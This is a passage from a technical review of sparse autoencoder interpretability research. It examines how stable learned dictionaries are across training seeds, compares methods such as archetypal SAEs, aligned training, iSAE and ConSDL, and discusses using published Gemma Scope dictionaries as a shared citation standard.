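Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem, with cosine similarity itself. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because both point almost straight along the first axis. But subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so points that are close together and far from the origin have high cosine similarity however they are arranged. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction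 from Earth.

Centroids inherit the mean of the activations they summarize. On Pythia, the average similarity between pairs of centroids was 0.362 before centring (subtracting the mean) and 0.002 afterwards. On DINOv2, it was 0.298 before and −0.001 afterwards.

An offset of this size can noticeably inflate a stability score. Suppose every direction in two dictionaries is the sum of the same mean and an individual part perpendicular to it, with the mean supplying 36% of the squared length. If the individual parts of two directions have a similarity of r, the whole directions have a similarity of

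0.36 + 0.64r

Unrelated directions then score 0.36 instead of zero, and an r of 0.53 reaches the usual threshold of 0.7. Archetypal directions are especially prone to this problem because they are averages of centroids. An ordinary SAE's directions are less likely to include the mean, since the decoder's bias can supply it.

It is unclear whether the problem affected the published scores. Standardizing the activations, as the archetypal paper describes, would have removed the mean. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. They conclude that the published scores lack the correction, though the code used to produce the paper's tables may have differed from the public version.

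The original results limit how much a shared mean could have raised the stability score. Fel and colleagues report that the relaxed archetypal dictionary on DINOv2 had a stable rank of 5.89. Stable rank is the total squared length of the directions divided by the largest amount that lies along any single line, so at most 1/5.89, or 17%, of the squared length could come from a shared mean. Even if the full 17% did, removing the mean would lower the stability score only from 0.927 to about 0.91. The shared start is a much more serious objection.

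### Limits of the ablation

The ablation was small, covering one image class and one layer of one language model. It used the example code's settings without tuning them. The SAEs in the table trained for 20 epochs, whereas Fel and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on all of ImageNet, with more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens per epoch. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that the constraint might help in other settings and that longer training might change how the methods rank. They also present a rival remedy in *Aligned Training* (2026).

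Because the published code uses a shared start, the original comparison can't establish that archetypal SAEs stabilize, and a larger ablation wouldn't change that. The claim that the constraint slows stabilization in general is much less certain, because it rests on one Pythia experiment whose random start may have been unfavourable.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in June 2026, still cite archetypal SAEs as a way to reduce instability.

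The ablation didn't test the other advantages claimed for the design. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each image combining four objects such as birds or gems, and measured how accurately single latents detected each object. On DINOv2, the plain archetypal SAE (without Λ) averaged 0.948, compared with 0.814 for TopK and 0.768 for k-means. Since k-means did worst, centroids alone don't explain the improvement. The comparison didn't include an ordinary SAE that started from the same centroids, which might have matched the archetypal SAE.

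### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

A shared start also complicates comparisons within Gemma Scope. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs began from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of that matching probably depend on the shared seed.

If SAEs at two neighbouring layers have the same shape and draw their initial weights in the same way from the same seed, latent 500 starts in the same direction in both. A layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and training may pull both latents towards the same feature. With separate seeds, the two layers might have had fewer matching latents.

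This explanation is plausible, but Paulo and Belrose did not test it. Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so some matches would probably remain even with different seeds. The direct test is to train SAEs on neighbouring layers twice, once with a shared seed and once with separate seeds, and compare the number of matches.

Another check, which needs no training, is to count the matched latents that have the same index in both dictionaries. If the shared seed played no part, such pairs should be rare, because a random one-to-one matching produces about one on average, whatever the dictionary size. Hundreds of them would be a clear sign of the shared start.

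The seed may also affect Leask and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12. The effect is harder to predict here because the dictionaries differ in size, so the same seed can give them different starting directions, depending on how the code draws its random numbers. If the starting directions did overlap, the two dictionaries would look more alike than they otherwise would, and the comparison would count too few of the larger dictionary's latents as new.

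### When a shared start is useful

A shared start is a reasonable choice when the aim is to make the entries of several dictionaries correspond. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) uses one for separate SAEs on music recordings at different pitches. One SAE starts at random and serves as an anchor. The researchers run it on matching moments of the original and pitch-shifted recordings and note which latents are active on each. They then build the starting directions of the other SAEs from those of the corresponding anchor latents. This makes it easier to follow a feature as the music moves up or down in pitch. The researchers add that it doesn't give any latent a fixed meaning, because the anchor starts at random and the numbering can change between runs.

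Laboratories could likewise agree on a starting dictionary, so that latents with the same number would often correspond across layers or successive versions of a model. The correspondence would be imperfect, since even on the same layer of Pythia, ordinary SAEs with the same starting centroids ended 0.112 apart. Laboratories that need identical entries would do better to share one trained dictionary.

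Retraining can't test whether a feature is real if the runs share a start. In the extreme case, a researcher freezes the decoder at its random starting values. Two runs with the same seed then have the same dictionary and a stability of 1, even though the data had no influence on the dictionary's directions. Common tests might not reveal the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that frozen dictionaries scored nearly as well as trained ones on several of them.

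Centroids are less arbitrary than random directions because they come from the data. But the result of k-means also depends on its random seed, which sets the starting points, and on the sample of activations. The archetypal runs shared one set of centroids, so their agreement can't show whether another run of k-means would have produced the same ones. If separate runs of k-means on separate samples led to SAEs with nearly the same dictionary, that would be evidence of structure in the activations.

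Stability scores would be much easier to interpret if researchers also reported the distance between the dictionaries before training. A final distance of 0.17 shows that the data and the loss brought the dictionaries closer together if they started 0.85 apart, but it means they moved apart if they started at a distance of zero.

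## Training methods meant to return the same dictionary

Agreement between dictionaries counts in a method's favor only if the dictionaries started out different. The methods proposed in 2025 and 2026 address different suspected causes of disagreement, including a loose link between encoder and decoder, latents that overlap too much, and activations that the encoder gets wrong. Most were tested only against an ordinary SAE, and the papers measured agreement in different ways.

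### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Training can move a latent's encoder row and decoder column apart. *Aligned Training*, by Brzozowski and Chung, treats this as a main source of instability. They define a latent's alignment score as the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column. In published SAEs for three language models, the scores fell into two groups, near 1 and near 0. Latents with low scores tended to lack a close match in another dictionary (the correlation was 0.65).

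A single latent shows why 1 is the natural value. To rebuild an activation x exactly, it needs (e·x)d = x, and since x then lies along d, this requires e·d = 1. Aligned training imposes this condition on every latent. It trains a free vector a and computes the encoder row from it:

e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

With d = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), the encoder row is (1, 0.5). The formula fixes the part of the row along d and leaves the perpendicular part free. It doesn't change the loss or add a setting to tune.

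Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and dictionaries of 4,096 to about 65,000 latents. They report better reconstruction at the same sparsity and almost no dead latents, whereas about 20% of the latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs of the smallest size. To measure stability, they compared TopK SAEs on Gemma with about 65,000 latents and k = 20. A plot of the average distance to the nearest neighbour in another run shows that the aligned SAEs were closer together throughout training, but the paper gives no before-and-after scores.

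Fewer dead latents could account for part of this gain. Suppose 20% of a dictionary is dead and matches at a chance level of 0.15, while the live latents match at 0.8, for an average of 0.67. Reviving the dead latents could raise the average to 0.80 without making any other latent more repeatable. The runs were also short, so the aligned SAEs may only have converged sooner. Brzozowski and Chung also trained for 500 million tokens, but for those runs they report only reconstruction and dead latents. They don't describe the starting dictionaries. The formula doesn't change the decoder columns, so different seeds probably gave different starting dictionaries, but measuring the distance between them before training would confirm it.

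The constraint doesn't prevent absorption. In the earlier "starts with S" example, the general latent's decoder column s and encoder row s − w still have a dot product of 1, so an aligned SAE can learn the same gap.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on large weights instead. In its L2 form, the penalty is proportional to

‖E‖² + ‖D‖²

where each term is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If e·d has to be about 1 and d has length one, the shortest possible encoder row is d itself. The penalty therefore pulls the row towards the column, including the perpendicular part that aligned training leaves free. It also makes absorption slightly more expensive, because s − w has a squared length of 2 and s has one of 1.

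On Pythia 70M, a small L2 penalty increased the share of features common to three TopK runs. It also roughly doubled the success rate of steering (changing a model's output by activating a latent), but hardly changed the average description score. The penalty made the greatest difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the researchers combined it with unit-length decoder columns and "tied initialization". This term normally means that each decoder column starts as a copy of its own encoder row, as in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, not that different seeds start from the same weights.

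### The same directions with different activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a stricter standard. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with decoders D and D′ and encoders f and f′. The SAE design is nearly identifiable if a single reordering Π, which may also flip signs, makes both of these differences small:

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

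‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x. The definition thus asks for the same activations as well as the same directions.

The condition on activations is needed because two runs can have matching dictionaries and still use different latents for the same input. With the first section's three-direction dictionary, for example, two runs might rebuild (3, 4) from different latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but uses different latents on some inputs.

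Their design, the identifiable SAE or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE in two ways. It keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative and one latent can cover both a direction and its opposite. It also regularizes the dictionary so that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Older theory requires this for every possible combination of a few latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, which they form by pooling the latents active on any two inputs. If two latents each have an activation of 1 and their directions have similarity c, then ‖z‖² is 2 and ‖Dz‖² is 2 + 2c, so δ must be at least c. The regularization therefore pushes their directions towards right angles.

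Nelson and colleagues report better stability and lower reconstruction error than with an ordinary TopK SAE. They also note that an encoder with a single matrix may be too simple to find the right activations, a problem these two changes don't remove.

### A separate calculation for each input

*Beyond SAEs*, published in October 2026, starts from that problem. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder at all.

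Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0). The correct latent values are 1 and 0, but an encoder whose rows equal the decoder columns returns 1 and 0.6 because the directions overlap. A different encoder matrix would fix this for two latents in two dimensions, but no single matrix gets every combination right when there are more latents than dimensions. If training then adjusts the dictionary to fit the wrong latent values, the learned directions can become wrong too.

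ConSDL instead searches for the best activations for each input by minimizing

½‖x − Da − c‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

where a is the list of activations. The search starts from zero and repeatedly nudges every activation in the direction that reduces the error. In the example, without the penalty, a simple version of the search gives 0.63 and 0.38 after one step and 0.72 and 0.28 after two, and it keeps moving towards 1 and 0. ConSDL uses a faster version of the search, with 30 steps in the paper's cost measurements.

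As in a ReLU SAE, the penalty makes the activations too small, so ConSDL refits the active latents' activations without it. It then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on pairs of latents that are active together and whose similarity exceeds a set margin. On Pythia 160M, with neither the refitting nor the similarity penalty, most of a dictionary of 12,288 latents died and agreement between seeds was 0.29. Adding only the refitting raised agreement to 0.84.

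To test whether encoders lose information, the researchers froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and recalculated the activations by search. On artificial data with 3,072 true features, the correlation between a TopK SAE's activations and the true ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 true features, the TopK SAE had found almost none of the true directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.05. Because better activations can't fix a bad dictionary after training, ConSDL uses search throughout training.

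In all 16 artificial settings, with up to 12,288 features, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of at least 0.92 to the true ones. TopK's average fell as low as 0.18, close to chance. Slow convergence may explain some of that failure. The SAEs made five passes over a million examples, while Liu's TopK dictionaries, on a much smaller problem, kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. The artificial data also suit ConSDL well, because they are exact sparse sums of directions and the dictionary had the correct size.

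### Seven methods under one protocol

*Beyond SAEs* also compares ConSDL with six kinds of SAE, including iSAE, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers used dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, and tested each size with about 32, 64 and 128 latents active. They trained every configuration with three seeds that changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so no method benefited from a shared start.

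In the next table, dictionary agreement is the average similarity of decoder directions after one-to-one matching, much like Song and colleagues' PW-MCC. Activation agreement is the average correlation between the activations of matched latents. Usable latents are neither dead nor near-duplicates of others. These three columns are averages over all models and settings. Training time is for 12,288 latents on Pythia. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time according to what remains to be reconstructed.

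| Method | Dictionary agreement | Activation agreement | Usable latents | Training time per token (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 10.45 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 7.14 |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.02 |

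ConSDL leads on both kinds of agreement, but it takes ten times as long to train as TopK. Computing activations with the finished dictionary, which users must do for every input, takes 22 times as long. These times exclude running the language model itself, which takes equally long for every method. Reconstruction is usually similar. One exception is Pythia with 3,072 latents and about 120 active, where ConSDL explained 86% of the variance and TopK 95%.

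The advantage also depends on the model. On Pythia with 6,144 latents and about 35 active, a plain ReLU SAE scored 0.89 on dictionary agreement and 0.80 on activation agreement, slightly above ConSDL's 0.86 and 0.77. The ReLU SAE explained a little less of the variance (86% against 90%), and about a tenth of its latents were near-duplicates, which can inflate agreement scores. Removing near-duplicates from a version of ConSDL without its similarity penalty lowered agreement on CLIP from 0.85 to 0.78. Still, there is little reason to use ConSDL on Pythia.

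The selection of settings favoured ConSDL and ReLU because the team chose their penalties partly by the score that the table reports. Researchers cannot directly set the number of active latents in either method, so the team considered penalties that brought the number within 15% of the target and chose the one with the highest product of dictionary agreement and usable latents.

The ReLU results help explain the earlier conflict over whether TopK or ReLU latents repeat better. On GPT-2 with 12,288 latents and about 30 active, 59% of the ReLU latents were dead and agreement was only 0.42. With about 133 active, 1% were dead and agreement was 0.84. If dead latents match at the chance level of 0.16, the live ones in the sparser SAE must have averaged about 0.80. Dead latents can therefore make a ReLU dictionary look very unstable even when its live latents repeat well. This supports the explanation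 that dead latents lowered Song and colleagues' ReLU score.

It is unclear whether iSAE's activations, which Nelson and colleagues wanted to stabilize, repeat better or worse than TopK's. Its directions agree somewhat better than TopK's, while its activations score much lower. However, two tables in *Beyond SAEs* give different activation scores for iSAE in the same setting (CLIP with 12,288 latents and 128 active), 0.37 in one and 0.59 in the other, while TopK has 0.50 in both. The treatment of signs might explain the difference. If an iSAE latent and its match point in opposite directions, their activations have a correlation near −1, and a calculation that ignores the sign flip counts agreement as disagreement.

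The comparison leaves out aligned training and weight regularization, as well as archetypal SAEs, because the researchers couldn't get stable results from the archetypal ones. The scores in the original papers can't be used instead, because they measure different things. *Aligned Training* averages over nearest neighbours, while the paper on weight regularization counts shared features. Even a common measure would not be enough, because sparsity strongly affects the scores. For TopK dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained on Pythia, agreement falls from 0.84 with 32 active latents to 0.70 with 128, a larger drop than the average gap between TopK and ConSDL.

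### Ordering the latents, or pooling the runs

Wang and colleagues (2025) propose giving the latents a fixed order, which removes the freedom to permute them. One way to create an order is to extend the Matryoshka loss from a few nested dictionaries to every possible one, so that the first latent is trained to reconstruct as much as it can alone, the first two as much as they can together, and so on. Suppose one latent removes 5 units of squared error and another removes 3, out of a total of 8. With the stronger latent first, the error is 3 after one latent and 0 after both. With the weaker one first, it is 5 and then 0, so the loss is lower when the stronger latent comes first.

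The matching between runs already ignores the order of latents, so a fixed order can improve agreement only indirectly, if the extra losses favour one set of directions over others that would otherwise do equally well. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest agreement of the seven methods, which is discouraging. They order groups of latents rather than single ones, so strict ordering might do better. Even then, thousands of latents in a large dictionary would be almost equally useful, and small differences between runs could change their order.

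Pooling keeps only the latents that recur across runs, without trying to make the runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues built a pooled dictionary from their GPT-2 runs, which had different starting weights. Their anchor run had roughly 8,500 stable latents.

Pooling more runs does more to filter out latents that don't reappear reliably. A latent that reappears in 60% of runs has a 36% chance of being in both of two other runs, so pooling three runs would let many such latents through. With ten runs, the chance of it being in all nine others is only 1%. Ten TopK runs take about as long to train as one ConSDL run, and the pooled dictionary can keep a fast encoder. A fair test of a pooled dictionary needs new runs, because its latents were selected for agreeing with the old ones.

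Pooling also discards directions that help reconstruction, and Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary moved back towards some of them with further training. Keeping such a dictionary repeatable therefore means freezing its directions, which makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

### A method can repeat perfectly and be wrong

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. It needs no random start, so it returns the same directions for the same activations, apart from their signs, as long as no two directions have exactly the same amount of variation.

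Suppose a network has two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), that vary independently and by the same amount. The principal components are then

(0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89)

The first principal component lies halfway between the two features, and the second is perpendicular to it. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly, and two runs agree perfectly, but neither component is one of the network's features. After one-to-one matching, their similarities to the true features are 0.89 and 0.45 (ignoring signs), averaging 0.67. By the usual threshold of 0.7, the first component would count as a match, although it responds to both features and doesn't distinguish between them. More runs or more data would not reveal the error, because PCA can return only perpendicular directions and these features are 53 degrees apart.

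iSAE and ConSDL both stabilize a dictionary by restricting its latents. iSAE's regularization pushes latents towards right angles, and ConSDL penalizes latents that are active together and too similar. If the network's own features overlap, either restriction could make the runs agree on directions that are slightly wrong. This is less of a concern for ConSDL, because its penalty applies only when the similarity between latents exceeds the margin.

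*Beyond SAEs* tested MP-SAEs on artificial data with 3,072 true features, some far more common than others. In this setting, dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.56 to each other but only 0.20 to the true features, barely above chance. The number of latents with near-duplicates, averaged over four similarity thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, was 780, about a quarter of the dictionary. That is what one would expect if nearly every latent had a near-duplicate at 0.6 and almost none did at the higher thresholds. All the latents probably leaned towards one common direction, such as the mean activation, which would be the same in every run. Activation agreement was only 0.06, so reporting it alongside dictionary similarity would have exposed the problem here, but it would not do so for PCA, whose activations also repeat across runs.

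Across all the artificial settings and methods, agreement between seeds still correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90. Agreement is thus a reasonable guide when a method's failures vary with the seed, but it is misleading when the method fails the same way every time. A researcher with only real activations can't easily tell which situation applies.

### Agreement across dictionary sizes

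PCA is also stable across sizes, since its first 100 components are the same whether one computes 100 or 500. There is no comparable result for the SAE methods, and the most repeatable of them may do worse than ordinary SAEs when the dictionary size changes.

*Beyond SAEs* compares dictionaries of 3,072 latents (about 32 active) with dictionaries of 12,288 (about 128 active), considering only latents that recurred across seeds. In ConSDL, 45–55% of these latents in the smaller dictionary had two or more counterparts in the larger one with a similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 12–37% for ReLU and much lower for TopK.

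For example, the smaller ConSDL dictionary for CLIP had a latent for golden retrievers. The larger one had six related latents, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, with similarities of only 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. ReLU and TopK kept nearly the same golden retriever latent at both sizes, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. *Beyond SAEs* presents the six latents as finer detail, which is useful for studying how CLIP recognizes a retriever. But ReLU or TopK is better, at least in this case, for citing a golden retriever latent without specifying the dictionary size. The number of active latents also quadrupled, so the larger dictionary may not be the only cause of the splitting.

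The other methods leave the question open. Nelson and colleagues' definition compares SAEs with the same number of latents, and *Aligned Training* tests several sizes but compares seeds only within one size. Cutting off a dictionary with ordered latents at any point gives a smaller dictionary, but one trained separately at that size need not match it, because its latents don't also have to work with the later ones. Pooling could cover both sources of variation if researchers kept only latents that recur across seeds and sizes. The resulting dictionary would favour broad latents that larger SAEs don't split, and would lose features that only a large SAE can learn.

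## Published dictionaries as an agreed standard

Researchers can share a vocabulary even if separate training runs produce different features, as long as they use the same published dictionary. When one laboratory trains a dictionary and publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has the same latents under the same numbers. Researchers who study Google's Gemma models often work this way, partly because few of them could afford to train their own dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of SAEs that took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models.

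### One layer, many dictionaries

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | All |
| Dictionary sizes for one layer's residual stream | Up to seven, from 16,384 to about a million | Up to four, from about 16,000 to about a million |
| SAEs for chat models | Three layers of 9B | All five models |
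| Seeds | One for the whole collection | Extra seeds for one combination of size and L0 at selected layers |

Both collections have separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and several sparsity levels for each size. The residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has SAEs of all seven sizes. One dictionary of each size would together have about 2.1 million latents for that layer.

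A latent's number is the position of its column in the decoder matrix. The first collection has more than 2,000 SAEs, each with at least 16,384 latents, so it contains more than 2,000 latents numbered 6510, including Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" latent. To identify that latent, a citation has to include the release, the language model, the layer, the site within the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity level and the number. It also has to distinguish base models from chat models, which Google DeepMind keeps in separate repositories.

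Software combines most of this into two strings. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for the SAEs of a chat model with 4 billion parameters, gives the example of a release called "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post" and an SAE called "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". Adding the latent's number would make this a complete citation, but the example seems to be wrong. According to McDougall and colleagues' list, the SAEs in this folder should be for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The page also says the SAEs were trained on the 270M model, so somebody probably copied the text from that model's page.

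Papers often introduce the collection as a whole. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, describes Gemma Scope 2 as a suite of tools for the Gemma 3 family. This description is enough to credit the release, but a claim about a particular latent should also include the other details.

Most people encounter these latents on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each one. The page shows passages on which the latent is active and a short description, usually written by a language model. The description is easier to remember than the latent's number but works poorly in a citation, because many latents can have similar descriptions and a better language model might later describe the same latent differently.

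### The argument from convention

The case for treating such a release as a standard runs as follows:

1. A processor's designers choose its instruction set. They don't discover it.
2. Publishing a dictionary's weights fixes its entries as firmly as a manual fixes the entries of an instruction set.
3. A chosen list can serve as a standard if its entries are fixed.
4. So a published dictionary can serve as a standard, even if another seed would have given a different one.

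The first premise is hard to dispute. Arbitrariness alone doesn't rule out a standard, since instruction sets are standards with arbitrary encodings. The designers of x86, for example, could have given "return" a byte other than C3, and the manual would be just as useful.

The second premise is true of the latents but not of their meanings. Lieberum and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had a negligible effect on reconstruction, although a latent very close to its threshold might still switch on or off. But the file doesn't contain a definition of any latent. Intel's manual defines C3 as a return, whereas "starts with S" is a hypothesis about latent 6510, and it is partly false because the latent is inactive on "short".

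Whether the third premise holds depends on what the standard is for. Astronomers divide the sky into 88 constellations with agreed boundaries. Any observer who hears of "a new star in Cygnus" knows where to look, even though the stars of Cygnus lie at very different distances and are mostly unrelated. A frozen dictionary can be a standard in this sense, because two researchers who cite the same latent always mean the same direction.

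A chip follows its instruction set, but Gemma runs without its SAEs, so Google can't make the model use a dictionary's directions by publishing that dictionary. The argument therefore supports using published dictionaries as a standard for citing latents, but not the claim that their entries are Gemma's own units.

Inserting an SAE's reconstruction into Gemma would make the dictionary part of the computation, but it would also change the model slightly and usually make it less accurate. Lieberum and colleagues found that the model's predictions consistently worsened more when the reconstruction replaced the residual stream than when it replaced an attention or MLP output, even though the SAEs left similar shares of the variance unexplained. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass on, while a single attention or MLP output is a small addition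 to it.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Unlike the x86 manual, which has an entry for every instruction in a working program, an SAE's dictionary does not account for all of an activation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports that SAEs trained on two vision models left 10.5% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 9.6% at layer 11 of SigLIP. Because variance is a squared quantity, the error is typically about a third as long as the activation, measured from the mean (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

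SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values had errors of 18.5% and 14.0% on the same two layers, though they needed far more active latents (1,177 against 552 on DINOv2). A fairly low error is therefore weak evidence for the particular directions in a dictionary.

The error also depends on the text. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile, it did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They think this is because the training text was mostly English. A researcher who uses the same dictionary on Portuguese text would therefore have a standard that covers less of what the model represents.

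To measure the effect of removing one latent without adding the SAE's reconstruction error to the model, a researcher can subtract that latent's contribution from the original activation instead of replacing the activation with the reconstruction. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE missed. The method doesn't help show that something is absent from the model, because it could be in the part that the SAE missed.

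### When the model changes

C3 has kept its meaning through decades of new processors, but developers often retrain language models. The mildest change is fine-tuning, in which they train a base model further, for instance to answer questions in a chat.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B still work on the chat version. They generated 1,024 chat responses and replaced the chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions. The base model's SAEs harmed the predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did, but they were further behind on unexplained variance. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

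This is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favored the base SAEs. The team had trained the chat SAEs on ordinary documents in chat formatting rather than on real conversations, which may have made them worse. Also, a feature that matters little for predicting the next token may be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained the base SAEs further on the chat model's own responses to real user prompts. Each chat latent begins as a copy of the base latent with the same number, which makes the two easy to compare. But the two dictionaries agree partly because of this shared start, so their agreement alone can't show that fine-tuning left the model's features intact. Strictly speaking, the two latents also need separate citations, because their directions may have diverged during the further training.

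A new generation of models needs a new dictionary. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation directs users of Gemma 3 to the new release and keeps the old one available for Gemma 2. The numbering does not carry over between releases, so latent 6510 in one has no connection to latent 6510 in the other.

Even two networks with the same architecture and training task may be unable to share an SAE. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* argues that features match across separately trained networks only up to an unknown rotation. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but one represents French text along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). An encoder row of (1, 0) gives 1 on French text in the first network and 0 in the second. The post reports that the decoder directions of SAEs from different networks had an average similarity of about 0.9, but that an encoder trained on one network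 failed on another network's activations.

### Translating between dictionaries

If not everyone can use the same dictionary, a table of equivalent latents might be enough. Most of the matching methods discussed could produce such a table, but high similarity between two directions doesn't guarantee that one latent can replace the other.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this directly. The researchers removed a latent from a vision model's activations and recorded the change in the model's final output. They then did the same with its match from an SAE trained with another seed. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error of the translation is

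‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if this value is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the right direction, but by only half as much, barely passes.

The pass rate ranged from 12% to 70% across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, with 2,560 pairs in each. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the researchers shuffled the matches. So translation between seeds works for many latents, but the success rate depends heavily on the setting.

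The same error can be calculated at the layer where the SAEs sit. If c is the similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ the similarity of the two latents' activations across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Two latents with nearly identical directions (c = 0.95) and equal strength (r = 1) fail if they are often active on different inputs (ρ = 0.7), because the error is 0.67. For given values of c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared feature, have an error of at least 0.51 even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Later layers could shrink the difference, but they rarely did. A prediction based on this layer error was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, although the researchers added this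 analysis after seeing the main results.

Translating a whole explanation is harder than translating single latents. An attribution graph shows how strongly the latents active on a prompt influence one another and the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how much of one seed's graph can be rebuilt in another seed's dictionary, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. One-to-one matching scored only 0.22, while writing each vector as a combination of several vectors from the other SAE worked better.

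| Vectors allowed in each combination | Share of the graph reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.57 |

The gain from allowing combinations fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that different runs divide much the same space in different ways. But a reader couldn't use a table to look up a translation that uses 32 vectors for one and still loses over two fifths of the graph. Better methods may exist. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark from 2026, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which was under review at a journal when they wrote.

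### Repeating the analysis with another dictionary

Many conclusions can be checked without translating latents between dictionaries. A researcher can state the conclusion without latent numbers and repeat the whole analysis with another dictionary. For example, "Removing the first-letter information at this layer makes Gemma spell worse" is a claim about Gemma that a repeat analysis can support or undermine, whereas "Latent 6510 is inactive on 'short'" describes only one SAE. The researcher should choose the new latents by the same procedure as the old ones, rather than looking for the old ones' nearest neighbours, because the choice of latents is part of what needs testing.

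The second dictionary should differ in whatever might have produced the result. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, so researchers can test the effect of the seed without training anything. The first collection used one seed throughout, so researchers can vary the size and sparsity but can't get a fully independent run. The training text should vary too, because on GPT-2 Small, changing the text can alter the dictionary more than changing the seed does. For example, an SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a latent for Supreme Court citations.

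One successful repeat is only modest evidence that a conclusion holds across dictionaries. A conclusion that holds in half of all dictionaries will hold up in one repeat half the time, but in all of five repeats only about 3% of the time.

Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a case in which different dictionaries led to the same conclusion. They studied physics-informed networks, small networks that learn to output a solution to an equation, such as the one for heat flow, at a given position and time. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs, each with 512 latents, for each network. After one-to-one matching, the SAEs for the same network had an average similarity of about 0.35, and only 1.5% of latents reached 0.7.

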